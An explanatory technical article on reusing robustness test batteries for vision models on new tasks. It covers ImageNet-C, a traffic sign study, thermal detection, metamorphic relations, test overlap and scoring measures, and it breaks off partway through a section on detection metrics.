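# Moving a robustness test battery to a new perception task: which tests carry over and which must be rebuilt

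## What a robustness test battery is and where the transfer question came from

A robustness test battery is a fixed set of tests for a machine-learning model. Each test makes a controlled change to the model's inputs, such as added noise, a blur, a rotation or a shift in brightness, and measures how often the model still gives the right answer. Testers use batteries mostly on perception models, which interpret sensor data, for example by naming the object in a photograph, drawing boxes around the pedestrians in a street scene or transcribing a recording. Developers normally check these models on new examples from the same source as the training data, so they learn very little about how the models will perform with a dirty lens or a low sun.

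Writing a good battery takes a while, so anyone with a new perception task would like to reuse an old one. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, after its German name) and the Zurich company LatticeFlow, ran a battery on two models that recognise traffic signs. They expected the simpler tests to carry over to other vision tasks with little trouble, but thought the tests that imitate road conditions would need more work.

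### What goes into a battery

A battery needs a model, test data, perturbations and a score. The test data are inputs already labeled with the correct answer. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, that answer is a class, such as "stop sign". For other models it may be a box, an outline, a map of distances or a line of text. Perturbations are controlled changes to the inputs, each applied over a range of strengths. A rotation test might cover −15 to +15 degrees, so a model that passes it may still fail at 40. The score combines thousands of right and wrong answers into one number per test.

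After the scoring, somebody has to look for what the failures have in common. Berghoff and colleagues treat this as a required part of the method. In their scheme, the developer uses the failures to identify missing training images. The failures also lead to new tests, so the battery grows during testing.

Tests come in two kinds, and whether a test carries over to a new task depends on which kind it is. A basic test perturbs the input in a way that the tester can define without knowing what the model is for, such as rotating a picture by ten degrees. A task-specific test imitates a condition that arises from the place, object or sensor involved in one particular use. To add a sticker to a traffic sign, for example, the tester has to know where the sign is in the image and that people put stickers on signs.

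### ImageNet-C, the pattern most batteries copy

For images, most later batteries follow a design from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote software that produces damaged copies of them. They called the result ImageNet-C. It has 15 perturbations ("corruptions", in their vocabulary) in four groups:

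| Group | Perturbations | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement of small images, file compression |

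Each perturbation comes at five severity levels, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. All 15 perturbations are basic tests in the sense above, even fog, because the software lays a new random cloud over each picture regardless of what the picture shows.

To score a model, Hendrycks and Dietterich count its errors on one perturbation at all five levels and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. With *E* for the error rate of model *f* on perturbation *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

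$$CE_c^f = \left(\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f\right) \Big/ \left(\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}\right)$$

and the average over the 15 perturbations is the mean corruption error. The division is there because fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, and without it the hard perturbations would dominate the average.

Years of progress had made image classifiers more accurate, but damaged images still reduced their accuracy by about as much as before. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many mistakes on damaged images as AlexNet, a much weaker classifier. But it also made far fewer mistakes on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error and compared only how much each got worse, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

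They also said that developers should not train a model on the 15 perturbations and then report its score on them. They supplied four extra perturbations for tuning, one per group.

The pattern spread quickly. Hendrycks and Dietterich released versions for smaller image collections such as CIFAR-10. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) still uses the same 15 perturbations at five levels on three datasets. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues argue that models trained on huge scrapes of the web have already seen many blurred and over-compressed pictures, so good scores on ImageNet-C no longer show that a model can cope with something new. They replaced the perturbations with six deliberately bizarre ones, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, but kept five intensity levels for each.

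*BIRD* (2025), a paper on passing robustness from one network to another, states that the ImageNet-C perturbations can "readily" be applied to other datasets. That is true of the datasets in question, which are all collections of small labelled photographs, so the images change but the task stays the same. Even then, results may not be comparable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points to a second set of perturbations, from research on image quality, that uses the same names as the ImageNet-C set but different settings. Two laboratories can therefore both report a result for "motion blur" and have applied different amounts of blur.

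### Two ways of keeping score

ImageNet-C and the traffic sign study add up right and wrong answers differently enough to change which of two models scores better.

Average perturbed performance is the ordinary measure of the task, averaged over perturbations and severity levels. For a classifier the ordinary measure is accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. With *C* perturbations and *S* levels,

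$$A = \frac{1}{C \cdot S}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} \text{accuracy}_{c,s}$$

The mean corruption error is a version of this, with errors in place of accuracy and AlexNet as the unit.

The robustness score, which Berghoff and colleagues use, works image by image. The tester first sets aside every image that the model gets wrong without any disturbance. Of the rest, an image counts as robust only if the model gives the correct answer for every tested strength in the range. One failure anywhere and the image is out. If *D* is the set of images the model handles correctly to begin with, and *T* the set of all changes in the test, then

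$$R = \frac{\text{number of images in } D \text{ with a correct answer for every change in } T}{\text{number of images in } D}$$

In an invented example, two models each classify the same 100 undisturbed images correctly. A tester then rotates every image by 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 degrees, which makes 500 trials per model. Model A fails each image at exactly one angle, which varies from image to image with no pattern. It gets 400 of the 500 trials right, so its average perturbed performance is 80%, but its robustness score is zero because it gets no image right at all five angles. Model B classifies 70 of the images correctly at every angle and fails the other 30 at every angle. It scores 70% on both measures, which puts it behind A on average performance but well ahead on robustness.

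Real models rarely fail that neatly, but the two numbers do differ, and both are correct. The average is useful to someone who expects all the tested strengths to occur about equally often and cares about the overall rate of mistakes. The robustness score is useful to someone who cannot choose the angle at which a sign hangs and wants to know how many signs the model gets wrong from at least one angle.

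By definition, a robustness score cannot exceed the model's accuracy at the hardest single strength on the same images. Testing more strengths or a wider range can lower the score but cannot raise it. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a model with 86.5% robustness to rotations up to 15 degrees. For the other 13.5% of images, a search found a rotation that produced a wrong label. A tester can try only so many angles, and if the search misses a bad one, the image is counted as robust. So unless the tester has covered the whole range, a published robustness score is best read as an upper limit.

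Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case performance on everyday damage from worst-case performance against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker tailors to one model. The robustness score falls between the two because it takes the worst case, but mostly over everyday changes.

### The traffic sign study

On its page *Automated driving as an AI application area*, BSI describes the traffic sign work as its first look at whether it is possible to test the reliability of AI systems in different environmental conditions. A long technical report came out in 2020, and the 2021 paper is a shorter version of it. The paper does not cite Hendrycks and Dietterich. The closest earlier work it cites is a different benchmark of traffic signs under difficult conditions, so the two batteries were developed largely independently, although their sets of perturbations are similar.

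Berghoff and colleagues picked traffic signs partly because the operating conditions are so bad. Operating conditions are the places, light, weather, equipment and users for which a system is meant to work. A car's camera may have to capture signs at night or in snow, and the signs may be half hidden, bent or dirty. The camera may also be old or soiled. They contrast this with medical images and with face recognition at border control, where an operator can standardise the conditions much more.

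The data came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of colour photographs in 43 classes, one per type of sign. It has 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. The images are small, with the smallest about 25 pixels on a side.

The group trained two neural networks on it:

- The "pre-trained" model started from Inception-v3, a standard network that had already learned from ImageNet, and then learned traffic signs on top. It takes images of 299 × 299 pixels and reached 99.0% accuracy.
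- The "self-trained" model is a smaller network of the same type that learned from traffic signs alone. It takes images of 32 × 32 pixels and reached 97.4%.

On ordinary test images, then, there is little to choose between them.

The basic tests fall into four families. Noise tests add Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise. Pixel tests change pixels independently of one another within a budget. Under the L0 budget, a limited number of pixels may change by any amount, and under the L∞ budget, every pixel may change by less than a fixed threshold. Geometric tests rotate, shift, scale, shear, blur, sharpen or flip the image. Colour tests alter brightness, contrast, saturation, hue or colour depth, or remove colour.

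To these the group added two tests under the heading of stronger and task-specific properties. One is "adaptive brightness", which brightens some parts of the image and darkens others, as happens when sunlight falls unevenly on a reflective surface. The other puts a single sticker on the sign and varies its position, size and angle. These are the robustness scores in the paper:

| Test | Self-trained (97.4% accuracy) | Pre-trained (99.0% accuracy) |
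|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, uniform | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Pixels, L0 | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Pixels, L∞ | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, adaptive | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| Sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The pre-trained model scores higher in most rows, as expected of the more accurate model, but it scores only 2.1% on the L∞ test. For nearly every sign it reads correctly, some faint change across the whole image makes it misread the sign. The less accurate model passes that test on about half of the signs. Berghoff and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the structure of the two networks and the resolution of their inputs. Nobody could have predicted the pre-trained model's L∞ score from its 99.0% accuracy or its 96.8% on the other pixel test.

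The highest scores in the table may partly reflect how the models were trained. During training, the group showed both models randomly altered copies of the images, a routine practice known as data augmentation. The alterations included rotations between −15 and +15 degrees, changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1, random cropping, and occasional removal of colour. Both models did best on the hue and rotation tests. Berghoff and colleagues write that brittleness tracks, at least in part, how well the training images covered a given change. The match is loose, since both models did better on Gaussian noise, which was not among the alterations, than on uniform brightness, which was. A tester who takes the rotation test to a new model has no reason to expect 97% if that model never saw a tilted image in training. The effect of training on the tested perturbations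 comes up again with other tasks.

The results at the bottom of the table made the study interesting. A uniform change of brightness barely affects either model, but both stop recognizing a third or more of the signs when the brightness varies across the image. Stickers cause even more errors. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that the basic tests give a good baseline and that more comprehensive tests are needed to show the conditions under which a model is robust.

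That seems right, though the numbers support task-specific tests slightly less strongly than they appear to. Adaptive brightness is a generalisation of uniform brightness, so its search covers more possibilities, and its score cannot be higher if both tests allow the same maximum change. Some of the drop from 93.9% to 37.4% must come from that. Adaptive brightness also isn't specific to traffic signs. A tester could run it on photographs of dogs, so under the definition used above it is a strong basic test, even though the motivation for it came from roads. The sticker test is the only clearly task-specific test here.

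The sticker scores are also easy to misread. The pre-trained model's score of 27.2% means that for 73% of the signs, at least one sticker placement, size and angle fools it, not that a sticker fools it 73% of the time. Most stickers on most signs might do no harm, and an average over random stickers would show whether that is so. Both numbers matter to a car maker, but the paper reports only the worst-case score.

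The group also ran the perturbations in pairs, which usually made the results worse, and then sorted the failures by hand. For the "priority road" sign, the images that the self-trained model could not handle fell into recognisable groups: direct sunlight, very low brightness, something in front of the sign, and a background that resembled the sign. A developer can act on such a list, for example by collecting more pictures of signs against the sun. Berghoff and colleagues add that they trained both models with very limited resources and that a car maker's models would probably do better on average. The scores are evidence about two small research models from 2020, so the lasting contribution is the procedure.

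### The conjecture

At the end of the paper, Berghoff and colleagues discuss other uses. They make three points, each worded more cautiously than the last.

1. The basic tests have no specific connection to traffic signs and "can probably be transferred easily" to models that solve other computer vision problems.
2. The task-specific tests "may well need to be adjusted" to the conditions of the new use.
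3. The method as a whole "might also be generalised" to other kinds of data, such as sound or tables of figures, and to models other than neural networks.

The authors present moving the battery to other uses as a next step, but they did not test it. All of the paper's results concern traffic signs and come from one dataset and two networks.

Two of them returned to the subject with new colleagues in 2023, this time looking at regulation. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues drew up 50 generic requirements for AI in vehicles and tried to estimate the effort of moving a requirement from one use to another. The requirement closest to a robustness test is that performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error. They rated it as needing "major" work to make it concrete for each use, which is slightly at odds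 with "transferred easily". But the rating covers the whole requirement, including the choice of what counts as the worst case, and they judged the effort rather than measuring it. They again used traffic signs to try the requirements out in practice.

von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a set of conference slides by one of the two authors who worked on both papers, shows what such an audit looks like. The specification was accuracy above 90% in heavy rain. The model got 2,031 of 2,580 images right, or 78.72%, and failed. That is plain accuracy under a single condition, with no range of strengths and no image-by-image worst case, so even on the same task and at the same agency the scoring had changed within three years. The slides list instructions for adapting the requirements to arbitrary uses among the open tasks.

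If "easily" in the first part means only that the software that rotates or blurs a traffic sign will run on any image file, the claim is true but not very useful. A tester also needs to know the correct answer after the change and to have a score that means something for the new task. In the traffic sign study, Berghoff and colleagues could apply even a perturbation as simple as a left-to-right flip only to signs whose class stays the same when flipped. Flipping an arrow that points left produces one that points right, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

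## Deciding which basic tests to keep

A tester can sort most of an old battery on paper before running any of it. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, gives two uses of a camera that need opposite behaviour. A surveillance system should detect a person at any size in the picture. A system that grades vegetables by size must not treat a large carrot and a small one alike. Liao leaves it to the developers to decide what their model should ignore. Three questions settle most cases:

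1. Can the cause of the change occur in the new sensor and processing chain?
2. Does the correct answer stay the same, change in a known way, or become undefined?
3. Does another test in the battery already measure the same weakness?

Someone who knows the equipment and the task can resolve the questions about cause and answer. Judging overlap requires trained models and computing time, so it comes last, when fewer tests remain.

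### Can the cause occur?

An image passes through several stages before a model receives it, and each stage can damage it. Stefan Becker and colleagues, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sort perturbations by stage in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Each perturbation gets one label for its main cause and another for its visible effect, such as noise, blur or a change of colour. There are four causes and eleven effects, which the group combines into twelve categories:

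| Cause | Categories | What the tester looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | weather; things blocking the view | where the sensor stands and what can come between it and the object |
| Sensor and optics | noise; blur | type of sensor, lens, exposure time, movement |
| Image processing | resolution; compression; colour; brightness; geometry; sharpness and contrast | every piece of software between sensor and model |
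| Transfer and system | faults in the data path | cables, memory, network |
| Varies | faults over time, such as flicker or dropped frames | whether the model works on video |

Sorting by cause goes back to *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021), which treats a picture as the product of a chain from the scene through the sensor to a last processing step. Its definition of robustness concerns pictures for which some part of the chain took an unlikely value, such as snow in Egypt or Florida. So a tester should keep rare conditions and drop only impossible ones, such as snow for a camera inside a sealed inspection booth.

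The visible effect alone is a poor guide to which tests to keep, because images that all look blurry can have different causes. Defocus depends on the aperture, the focus setting and the distance to each object, so near and far objects blur by different amounts. Motion blur depends on how far the camera or the object moves while the shutter is open. Smoothing by the camera's own software often affects the whole frame evenly. Becker and colleagues argue that a detector that handles a benchmark's artificial "Gaussian blur" may still fail on defocus or motion blur. A camera bolted above a motionless part can lose focus but cannot produce motion blur, so a tester would keep the defocus test and drop the motion test.

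The group's own lookup tables draw coarser distinctions than this argument does. They put defocus, zoom, glass and motion blur in a single category under sensor and optics. They also list the brightness test from ImageNet-C under image processing, although daylight is the usual cause of brightness changes on a road. Becker and colleagues call the doubtful assignments a convention, which seems fair, but it means that a tester has to determine the cause from the new system rather than the table.

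### ImageNet-C on thermal cameras

In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) adapted ImageNet-C to thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects emit instead of the light they reflect. They used LLVIP, a set of surveillance images with boxes around pedestrians, and FLIR, a set of images from a camera on the front of a car. They applied 14 of the 15 perturbations to both sets and left out glass blur only because they had no fast software for it. They did not select perturbations based on whether their causes exist in thermal imaging.

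Some of the basic tests don't carry over to a thermal camera, at least in their original form. The brightness test imitates changing daylight, which a thermal camera does not record, although a change in the camera's gain might look similar. The snow test whitens the picture, but real snow is cold and should look dark in a thermal image that shows warm things as bright. Snow can still occur, so the tester has to rebuild this test rather than drop it.

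Medeiros and colleagues took a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, that had been trained on ordinary colour photographs, and retrained all of it on thermal images. Its average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 100, was 93.7 on undamaged LLVIP images. At the highest severity level, it fell to 88.9 under JPEG compression, 35.4 under the brightness test, 13.5 under snow and 0.0 under reduced contrast.

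The pedestrians were still detectable in the low-contrast images, since the same detector scored 47.5 on them without any thermal training. The retrained detector's score of zero therefore means that it missed the pedestrians, not that the software had erased them. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that contrast matters so much because thermal images have little of it to begin with. Low contrast also occurs in practice, since on a hot day a road can come close to the temperature of a person's skin. Of the 14 tests, this is probably the one most worth keeping, for these reasons rather than for the lighting conditions it imitates in ImageNet-C.

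The choice of tests can also affect which model looks better. Medeiros and colleagues compared the fully retrained detector with one in which they had retrained only the final layers. Across all 14 tests, the fully retrained detector averaged 56.4 and the partly retrained one 71.0. Without snow, frost, fog and brightness, the averages are 64.3 and 69.7. Without contrast as well, they are 71.4 and 71.7. Nearly all of partial retraining's advantage comes from these five tests, and at least two of them imitate something that a thermal camera would record differently.

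### What happens to the correct answer?

To decide which basic tests to keep, software testers can use metamorphic relations, which pair a known change in a program's input with the change that should follow in its output. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) explains that this method is attractive because the tester compares two runs of the program and needs no labelled answer. For example, an image search engine should still return pictures of the same category after a harmless alteration to the query picture, even though nobody can write down the right results for every query.

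Let $y(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$, and let $\tau$ be the perturbation. The tester looks for a rule $\sigma$ that turns the old correct answer into the new one:

$$y(\tau(x)) = \sigma(y(x))$$

- If $\sigma$ leaves every answer as it was, the test carries over unchanged.
- If $\sigma$ changes the answer in a way the tester can write down, the test carries over with a changed answer.
- If no such rule exists, the tester drops the test or limits it to inputs for which a rule does exist.

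*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) uses the same division for text. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted sentiment of a film review, while changing "good" to "not good" should reverse it. *TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic light detection, has one relation for changes in weather and camera and another for changes to the lights themselves. If software recolours a red light green, the detector should give the same output except for the colour.

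A relation can also be looser than an equation. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes relations in which the new output only has to be a subset of the old one, as when someone adds a filter to a search. Similarly, a detector may find fewer pedestrians in a cropped street scene than in the full image, but it should not find any new ones.

If a test only compares two runs, a model that labels every picture "stop sign" will pass whenever the answer should stay the same. The robustness score avoids this problem by counting only inputs that the model got right on the first run. For those inputs, comparing the second output with the first is the same as comparing it with the correct answer.

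*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls blur, noise, rotation and similar changes "safe" because they preserve the true label, however much they alter the pixels. This is true for photographs of dogs and cars, but whether a change preserves the label also depends on the task, and the claim easily fails on other tasks.

**Flipping a traffic sign.** Berghoff and colleagues left out every sign whose class would change when flipped, but they could have kept some of them. The German benchmark has four pairs of signs that mirror each other, such as "turn left ahead" and "turn right ahead", and flipping one of these only requires swapping its label for the other's. A mirrored 30 speed limit, however, is not a real traffic sign, so none of the 43 classes is correct for it.

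How rotation affects the correct answer in digit reading depends on the angle and the digit. A 6 tilted by ten degrees is still a 6, but at 180 degrees the correct answer is 9, and at 90 degrees there is no agreed answer. A half turn leaves an 8 unchanged but not a 3. The tester therefore has to choose a range of angles as well as decide whether the correct answer should stay the same. Because there is no sharp angle at which a 6 stops being a 6, the safest range ends well before people start to hesitate.

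**Changing the hue of a skin photograph.** Both traffic sign models were relatively robust to changes of hue, but colour is part of the evidence for a model that judges skin lesions. Two phones will render the same skin slightly differently, and that difference should not change the diagnosis. A larger shift turns a red rash blue, and no rule gives the right diagnosis for a blue rash. The tester therefore keeps hue changes no larger than the differences between real cameras and drops the rest.

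Mirroring a chest X-ray appears to leave the correct answer unchanged if the model only reports whether the lungs show pneumonia. If the model reports pneumonia in the left lung, the correct answer for the mirrored image is the right lung. Mirroring also moves the heart, which normally sits mostly on the left of the chest, to the right, as in a rare condition in which the organs develop in mirror image. A model that lists such conditions should report one for the mirrored image.

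The correct answer for the mirrored X-ray also depends on why it is mirrored. If the patient's organs are reversed, the pneumonia is on the side where the picture shows it. If somebody stored the file the wrong way round, the pneumonia is on the other side, and it may be impossible to tell this from the picture unless the radiographer's side marker is visible. A hospital would want a warning in that case rather than a diagnosis. Traffic signs have the same ambiguity, because an arrow that points right in the image may be a real right arrow or a left arrow mirrored by a faulty camera. So the tester needs to decide what caused the mirroring before recording the correct answer.

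### Does another test already measure it?

Two tests overlap if models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Overlapping tests take extra time and give whatever they have in common extra weight in the average. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, proposed early rules for choosing among perturbations. They gathered 17 candidates from industrial uses such as video surveillance and production lines, and cut them to ten.

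They began by removing harmless perturbations. Their test model, which sorted photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, kept 81% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. They dropped JPEG compression and quantization (rounding pixel values to fewer levels) because the model kept over 97% of its accuracy under each.

That verdict doesn't reliably carry over to a new model and dataset. In the thermal study, JPEG compression at severity level 2 cut the retrained detector's score on FLIR images from 77.6 to 57.6, possibly because those images had already been compressed once. A tester should repeat the check on the new model and data, at realistic strengths, instead of copying the list. A test that proves harmless can't rank models that all pass it, but it may still be worth keeping because an auditor may want the pass on record.

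To find overlaps, Laugros and colleagues trained the same network several times, each time adding one kind of damage to the training images, and then tested it on the other kinds. These are the shares of accuracy that three of the networks kept under blur:

| Blur added in training | Defocus | Zoom | Glass | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Defocus | 98% | 94% | 98% | 94% |
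| Motion | 90% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Training on one blur protected the network against nearly all the others. Three kinds of noise behaved the same way, so the group kept one noise and one blur. They found no overlap among the remaining candidates.

Two years later they turned this experiment into a number. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, train one network on perturbation $c_1$, a second on $c_2$ and a third on clean images only. With $R_c^m$ for the share of accuracy that network $m$ keeps under perturbation $c$, the overlapping score is

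$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{std}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{std}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{std}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{std}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other perturbation by the benefit of training on the one being tested. For defocus and motion blur, the table gives 0.20/0.25 and 0.29/0.37, so the score is about 0.79. A score of 1 would mean that the two tests are interchangeable, and a score of 0 would mean that training on one doesn't help with the other.

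When Laugros and colleagues applied the score to ImageNet-C, they found strong overlap among its noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. This overlap gives those corruptions extra weight in the benchmark. They also looked at four models that other researchers had made more robust. One of them, DeepAugment, had a corruption error 22 points lower than an ordinary network's on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but only 10 points lower on the remaining seven tests. The other three also improved more on the noises and blurs.

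They also found two perturbations that don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints a plain border around the picture, and the other covers part of it with a plain square. Three of the four improved models did worse on both than the ordinary network. The square is similar to the sticker in the traffic sign study, but it can be applied without knowing where the sign is, so it is a basic test. That makes it a good candidate to add to any battery copied from ImageNet-C. The group suggests admitting a new test only if it overlaps with none already in the battery.

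Their next paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), suggests that this rule is too strict. The three researchers sorted 40 perturbations into six categories by overlap. Across 21 models, robustness to two perturbations from the same category had a mean correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories. They then built thousands of small batteries and checked how well each predicted the models' losses on unusual real images. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs with odd angles and backgrounds, the mean correlation was 0.695 with six tests from two categories, 0.757 with six tests from six categories, and 0.796 with 18 tests, three per category. A few overlapping tests seem to help a little, as long as every category has the same number of tests.

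The overlap results weaken the case for testing each kind of blur separately, but less than they seem to. All four blurs in the experiment were simulated in software, and their strength did not vary with the distance to objects as real defocus does, so they may resemble each other more than real blurs do. The protection also came from training on blur, which a new model may not have had. One blur test is a reasonable minimum, and a second makes sense where the equipment has two separate causes of blur and mistakes would have serious consequences.

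When several tests overlap, the one to keep is the one whose corruption the new task's sensor is most likely to produce. Laugros and colleagues list speckle noise as typical of radar and medical imaging, and salt-and-pepper noise as a result of errors in analogue-to-digital conversion. So speckle is a better choice than the usual Gaussian noise for an ultrasound scanner.

Some testers use ImageNet-C's four groups as a shortcut for choosing tests. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) takes one perturbation from each group (Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression) and adds six new tests for sensor and transmission faults. But the "digital" group mixes contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and compression, which Becker and colleagues place in four different categories. JPEG compression represents this group poorly because it overlaps with noise and blur. Contrast,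 on which the thermal detector scored zero, has no test of its own, although fog may cover part of it.

Measuring overlap properly takes a lot of computation. The overlap scores for ImageNet-C required thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. A quicker way is to run the candidate tests on whatever models are already available for the task and see which scores rise and fall together. This is worth doing because all the overlap results above come from classifiers of everyday photographs, and a tester has little reason to assume that they hold for X-rays.

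### Eight tests on five tasks

The table below applies the questions about cause and answer to eight common tests. The verdicts are judgements about assumed set-ups and would change with the equipment:

- The traffic sign model reads uncompressed frames from a car's camera.
- The pedestrian detector receives compressed video from a fixed thermal camera.
- The X-ray model reports findings by side and reads files that the hospital stores without loss.
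- The digit reader works on phone photographs of electricity meters.
- The vegetable grader judges size and ripeness under fixed lamps, from a camera wired directly to it at a fixed height above a conveyor belt.

The noise, blur and brightness tests carry over to all five tasks, which is consistent with what Berghoff and colleagues expected, that basic tests transfer easily. The answers change only in the tests that move or resize the image. For detection, the tester has to move the bounding boxes along with the image.

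| Test | Traffic signs | Pedestrians, thermal | Chest X-rays | Meter digits | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Keep: night driving | Keep: sensor noise | Keep: low doses give grainy images | Keep: dark cellars | Keep: sensor heats up |
| Blur | Keep: car moves | Keep: lens loses focus | Keep: patient moves | Keep: unsteady hand | Keep: belt moves |
| Compression | Drop: uncompressed frames | Keep: compressed video | Drop: lossless files | Keep: phones compress photos | Drop: direct link |
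| Brightness | Keep: daylight changes | Keep: stands for camera gain | Keep: exposure varies | Keep: flash and shade | Keep: lamps age |
| Hue | Keep: small shifts between cameras | Drop: no colour | Drop: no colour | Keep: colour does not affect the digit | Keep: small shifts only, since colour shows ripeness |
| Rotation | Keep: small angles, bent posts | Keep with a changed answer: boxes turn | Keep: small angles, patient leans | Keep: small angles, far short of turning 6 into 9 | Keep: any angle, they lie as they fall |
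| Flipping, left to right | Keep with a changed answer: swap left and right, leave out signs with numbers | Keep with a changed answer: mirror the boxes | Drop: correct answer depends on why the image is mirrored | Drop: most mirrored digits mean nothing | Keep: size and ripeness stay the same |
| Scaling | Keep: distance varies | Keep with a changed answer: boxes grow or shrink | Keep: patients differ in size | Keep: phone nearer or farther | Keep with a changed answer: a larger image means a larger vegetable |

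## Scoring outputs that are not a single label

Moving a pedestrian's box along with the image gives the expected output, but no detector will match that box exactly. The detector's box will be a pixel or two off, or will cut off a foot. The robustness score that Berghoff and colleagues used for traffic signs depends on the label staying correct, and a label is either correct or not. If boxes had to match exactly, practically every detector would fail even on undisturbed images, and a box two pixels off would be scored the same as a missed pedestrian.

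The tester has to choose a tolerance when scoring masks, depth maps and identity matches. A mask marks the pixels that belong to an object, and even a good one gets some pixels along the edge wrong. A depth map gives a distance for every pixel, and nearly all of those distances are slightly off. A face recognition system at a border computes how similar the traveller's face is to the passport photograph, and that score can be judged right or wrong only after somebody decides how high it must be for a match.

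### The ordinary measures

The usual measures all compare the model's output with an annotation, meaning the box, mask or map recorded as correct in the test data.

- Intersection over union (IoU, or simply overlap) is the area that the predicted region $A$ and the annotated region $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together: $IoU = |A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$.
- Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision $p$ (the share of predicted boxes that are hits) against recall $r$ (the share of objects found), where a hit is a box whose overlap with an annotation reaches a threshold $t$: $AP_t = \int_0^1 p_t(r)\,dr$.
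- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap for each of $K$ classes, averaged over the classes, for models that assign a class to every pixel: $mIoU = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$, with $TP$ for correct pixels, $FP$ for pixels wrongly given to the class and $FN$ for pixels missed.
- Absolute relative depth error is the average error in distance as a share of the true distance: $AbsRel = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |d_i - d_i^*| / d_i^*$, with $d_i$ for the predicted and $d_i^*$ for the true distance at pixel $i$.

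The overlap threshold in average precision (AP) sets how closely a predicted box must match the true one, and it differs between datasets. PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, counts a box as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. COCO, a larger collection, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. Most detection papers also average AP over classes and call the result mAP.

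For depth, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*, a benchmark for models that estimate distance from a single image, combine the relative error with $\delta_1$, the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one:

$$DEE = \frac{AbsRel - \delta_1 + 1}{2}$$

A perfect map has a depth estimation error (DEE) of zero, but very different maps can have the same nonzero DEE. Suppose one model places every pixel 20% too far away. Its relative error is 0.20, all its pixels are within the factor of 1.25, and its DEE is 0.10. Another model gets 90% of the pixels exactly right and places the remaining 10%, which might include a pedestrian, at twice their true distance. Its DEE is also 0.10. The cut-off at 1.25 can also exaggerate small changes. If a perturbation increases a model's overestimate from 24% to 26% at every pixel, its DEE jumps from 0.12 to 0.63.

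### Averages, ratios and worst cases

These measures describe one set of images. A battery produces dozens of such sets, one for each perturbation and severity level, and the tester has to combine the results.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C perturbations at five levels to PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. With $P_{c,s}$ for the dataset's own measure under perturbation $c$ at severity $s$, they define the mean performance under corruption and the relative performance under corruption:

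$$mPC = \frac{1}{15 \cdot 5}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} P_{c,s} \qquad\qquad rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{clean}}$$

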